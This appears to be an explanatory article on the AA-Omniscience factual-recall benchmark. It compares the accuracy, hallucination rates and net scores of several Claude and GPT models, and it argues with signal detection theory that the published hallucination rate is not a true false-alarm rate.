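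Anthropic's models from the previous months allow a closer comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026) published accuracy and hallucination rates for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the earlier version of the test, and the other columns are calculated from these rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% | 43 |
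| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% | 43 |

Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 points more right answers and 1.8 points more wrong ones, which looks like a shift in the criterion. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so the best policy is to answer whenever confidence exceeds 50%, and extra answers near that threshold don't change the score on average. If each wrong answer subtracted three points, Fable 5.1 would have scored clearly worse. Anthropic describes the same change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, which abstained less, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score.

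Models can also reach similar overall scores in different ways. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44, one point above Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra was not among the three most accurate entries, so it answered at most about 65% of questions correctly, and its hallucination rate can't have been above about 64%, compared with 73% for Fable 5.1. It gave fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 but made up for this by giving fewer wrong ones.

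The same model can behave quite differently on another test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had 71% accuracy on AA-Omniscience. On questions taken from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, it answered "unsure" 55% of the time and was wrong 12% of the time. Its hallucination rate on those questions, calculated as above, was 18%.

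Models' knowledge has improved a lot over the past year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored just above zero, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a version that is harder for most models because it leaves out questions that had become too easy. A shift in criterion alone could not produce such a gain, since a model that abstains more can't also answer more questions correctly.

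### Why the hallucination rate is not a false-alarm rate

A model's published hallucination rate can rise while the model becomes more useful. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, 14 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its net score was also 7 points higher.

In signal detection theory, the noise trials are fixed before the observer responds. The denominator of the hallucination rate, however, depends on the model's behaviour. It includes questions that the model could have answered but declined, which are misses, and excludes questions that the model got right by guessing.

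Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and each gives a wrong answer to 20 of the other 40, a false-alarm rate of 50%. The first model answers all 60 questions it can get right, so its hallucination rate is 20 wrong answers out of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50%. The second abstains at random and answers only 30 of the 60, so its rate is 20 out of 70, or 29%. The second model looks much more honest, although its abstentions are unrelated to whether it can answer correctly.

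A very small model can therefore top the ranking by abstaining on nearly everything. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the earlier version of AA-Omniscience, at 1%. On the current version, LFM3-1.7B, at 8%, is just behind the two Gemini models.

To estimate a proper false-alarm rate, testers would have to ask every question twice, once allowing abstention and once requiring an answer, and use the required answers to decide which questions were noise trials. They would also need questions about people like Edvin Tarrow, for whom there is nothing to recall. Every question in a test of factual recall has a right answer, so even a perfect score would not show what a model does when there isn't one.
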